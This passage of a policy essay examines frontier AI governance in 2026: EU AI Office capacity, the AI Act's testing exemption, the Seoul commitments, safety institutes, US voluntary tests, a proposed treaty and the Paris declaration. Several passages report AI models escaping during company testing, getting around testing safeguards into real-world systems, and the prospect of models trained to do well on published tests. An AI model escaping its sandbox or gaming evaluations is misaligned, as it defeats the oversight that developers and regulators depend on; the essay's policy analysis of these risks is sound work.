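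### An AI safety unit of about forty people

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, 38 of them in its AI safety unit. A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 in that unit. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the whole office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety unit, it would have only 76 people.

Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission whether it had the technical capacity to enforce the rules on advanced models. Virkkunen answered that the safety unit employed more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

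A staff of 40 is less worrying if the office concentrates on the most capable models, as Touzet recommends. It would then supervise 5 to 15 companies, with about three to eight people for each. The companies and their outside evaluators do most of the testing, so the office mainly has to read their reports and decide when to doubt them. But the novice example requires people who can judge whether a biology test means anything, and cybersecurity expertise won't help much with that.

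The Commission can draw on outside help, including a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. A simple majority of the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, and a third of its members can ask the office to request information from a company. The office may refuse to do so, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission. Its experts told Virkkunen that the leading developers' security and safety practices were inadequate and that many incidents might be going unreported, Euronews reported.

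### Does the Act reach testing before release?

The Act exempts research, testing and development, and the models escaped while the companies were testing them. More staff would not solve this legal problem. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting a model into service.

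An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates globally, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The Commission's reading makes sense as policy, since it would be strange if a company became liable for a model by selling it but not by letting it break into other people's computers. But the reading looks weaker as an interpretation of the exemption, because an accidental escape is hard to describe as a decision to put a product on the market. A court might well agree with Scannell.

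The Code gives the Commission some support. Its signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, recognize that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. They also promise to secure unreleased weights and to use sandboxes, or isolated test environments, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out. But a voluntary code meant to help companies follow the Act cannot extend it. If the Act does not cover testing, the Commission may be unable to fine a company for breaking those promises.

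The Commission's position also leaves a gap in the novice example. A company could finish training such a model and test it internally behind weak security, and by the official's account the Commission would not yet enforce the Act. It could step in once the company released the model in the EU, or perhaps once somebody had stolen the weights and the damage had reached the European market.

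## Safety institutes and international agreements

The European Commission can restrict a dangerous model in Europe, but no international body can restrict one worldwide. The closest thing to a global if-then commitment is still the promises companies made to governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more had joined by February 2025. They included Amazon, OpenAI, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced it. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

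This is the halt described in Karnofsky's 2024 paper, and it covers development as well as release. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate".

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks by late 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had published nothing: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI). IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having broken their promise. Because the commitments were voluntary, the worst consequence was being named on METR's list. Mistral AI has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which commits it to giving a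 regulator a framework.

The twelve frameworks also fall short of the promise behind them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers acknowledge that this is a harsh standard for such a young field. But they calculated that a company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would score 54 percent, so immature science explains only part of the shortfall.

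The assessment's finding about pauses matters more here than its scores. Most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they write about pausing development, and don't make clear who would decide, even though they had promised at Seoul not to go ahead. Several also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could allow the whole industry to lower its standards together. Two months after the assessment, the top scorer dropped its promise to pause.

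### What the safety institutes do

Karnofsky wanted AI safety institutes to publish nonbinding advice on where tripwires should lie and which safeguards should go with them. This would give the public a more ambitious standard to compare company policies with. The British and American institutes have instead put much of their effort into testing models, which requires the companies' cooperation.

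Safety institutes did not always get the access that developers had agreed to give them. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Access later improved, and Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that the British and US institutes jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

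Britain placed its institute, now the AI Security Institute, inside a government department. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Department of Commerce, and Congress has not passed the bills that would give it its own legal basis. Neither government set up its institute with the power to stop a release.

The British institute has also warned that its tests cannot certify that a system is safe. This matters less for a legal halt, because an official would need only good reason to think a model dangerous, which is easier to establish than proof of safety. The novice example is difficult because current biology tests often fail to show even whether there is good reason to think a model dangerous.

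Several countries' institutes also belong to a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its purpose is to make test methods and results comparable across countries. That would help if two institutes interpreted the same biology results differently, but it does not give the network the power to inspect AI companies.

### The White House's voluntary tests

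The Trump administration has set up its own testing scheme. It stepped up its work on AI security in April 2026, after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. Officials had finalized the tests by 3 August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the summer's break-ins, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026).

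A developer that takes part in the White House framework for testing AI models may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. Cailian Press (2026), a Chinese news service, reported that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency were to write confidential tests of the model's hacking ability. The threshold for which models need testing is also secret. As of 10 September, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

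This scheme goes further than California or the EU in one respect, because government agencies choose the tests, while California and the EU leave that largely to developers. But the scheme is voluntary, and the White House has not announced what would happen after a bad result. The tests measure only hacking, so a model could get a good result and still help a novice make a pathogen.

A reasonable argument for keeping the tests secret is that developers could train their models to do well on published ones. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible, and other governments from copying it. Karnofsky wanted early if-then commitments to build agreement on what later rules should contain, and a secret threshold can do little to build that agreement.

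### Why a national halt may not be enough

If a country halts alone, less careful developers elsewhere can take the lead, just as they can when a company pauses alone. Karnofsky called this a general problem with most ways of reducing AI risk. Scholefield and colleagues add that the harm would spread beyond the country that allowed it. The supply chain for AI hardware is also global, so checking compliance would take several governments.

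In the novice example, the attacker does not need a model from their own country. If a developer abroad published the weights of an equally capable model, a halt at home would only have delayed the attacker, and the length of the delay would depend on how far behind the foreign developer was. The delay could still be valuable. A government could use it to tighten controls on DNA synthesis, for instance, which Karnofsky says might make such weapons infeasible even for people with expert advice.

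### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would place any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power under international oversight. Auditors would then examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

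The amount of computing only determines which models get an audit. Outsiders would then use the audit's findings to decide whether to halt, which avoids the conflict of interest that Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

Treaty proposals differ widely in the threshold they set for oversight. Those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The lowest figure is a hundred-thousandth of California's threshold and would cover models far weaker than today's best.

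Critics object that any computing threshold is a poor measure of danger. More computing tends to produce more capable models, but this is an observed pattern and could break down. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so a fixed threshold would miss more and more dangerous models over time. Experts also disagree about whether the total should include computing used to run a model or to improve it after its main training run.

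Supporters answer that governments could revise the threshold, with suggestions ranging from every couple of months to once a year. The audits would also protect large models that are harmless, but would do nothing about a small model that could coach a novice, because nobody would audit it. Newsom made a similar complaint about SB 1047. A threshold based on abilities would avoid this problem in principle, but abilities are hard to predict before training, and one group that proposes such a threshold concedes that it may be hard to enforce.

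The auditors would face the same ambiguous tests as everyone else. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, recommends building tests that would persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomized trial with non-experts. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to produce evidence that their models are safe, though they accept that nobody can yet do this fully. Righetti's approach would let a model with unclear biology results proceed until someone had run a convincing test, while Miotti and Wasil's would hold it back.

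Verification may be the hardest part. Computing hardware is physical and comes from a concentrated supply chain, so governments have some chance of detecting a large training run. Examining the model itself is more sensitive. Some tests need deep access and security clearances, and an institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. Other institutes would then have to accept its results. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese organizations together did similar work. The United States would have to trust a Chinese finding that a Chinese model was safe, and China would have to trust American findings about American models, even though each country had a reason to be lenient with its own companies.

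Some researchers think a treaty is unattainable for now, because states are rivals and treaties are slow to negotiate and ratify. They favor nonbinding declarations that might lead to one. Governments produced two such declarations in the autumn of 2026.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They cited recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and into real-world systems. They asked companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks, and asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.

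The appeal's most ambitious request is for members of the United Nations to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The last function has the form of an if-then commitment between countries, in which the response to a crossed threshold is a meeting. The appeal does not propose any thresholds or ask that the institution be able to stop anyone.

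As published that day, the call had 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, France, Japan and the United Kingdom were not on the list.

### The Paris declaration

Those last three countries signed a different text seven weeks later, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which came out of a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies as signatories. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom)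 and nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI were on both lists, but Japan's Sakana AI was only on the first.

Governments, researchers and developers promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber misuse. They will also publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format. Developers commit to disclose known risks and, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", to support testing by independent evaluators.

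The wording on incidents is looser. The signatories commit in general terms to information sharing and early warning systems, but on practical arrangements they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

Developers also promise to build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This would have been relevant to the summer's escapes, but the declaration doesn't specify when a developer must shut a model down. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration contains no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak.

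The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. How much this adds depends on the country. The EU's AI Act already provides such standards, but American developers have no comparable federal standard.

### The United States and China

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign. Stanciuc reported that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The Trump administration has kept its own model tests voluntary.

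China attended the Seoul summit in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), but did not sign the governments' declaration there. It signed the declaration at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). So its absence from both of the autumn 2026 texts does not show that it rejects international statements on AI in principle. But a common threshold would do little about competition between American and Chinese developers if neither government accepted it.

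Canada's prime minister called the lack of global governance on AI an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026). The UN's secretary-general urged countries to establish AI safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

The Seoul commitments, the September call and the Paris declaration are all nonbinding. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it addresses human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

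### The novice example across borders

Suppose an American company that signed both the Seoul commitments and the Paris declaration has a model that may be able to coach a novice. The company would use its own framework to determine whether the model had crossed a threshold. The British institute or CAISI could test the model if given access, and could tell the company that its filters were too weak. Under the Paris declaration, the company should disclose the risk if it knows of it. If it released the model anyway, it would break its Seoul commitments, but no international body could order it to stop. The European Commission could restrict the model in the EU, but an attacker elsewhere could still use it.

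A developer outside these agreements could publish the weights of a similar model, and a later ban could not recall the copies that people around the world had already downloaded. The companies that signed in Paris "acknowledge" the danger of people removing safeguards from open models, but they do not agree to withhold any models.
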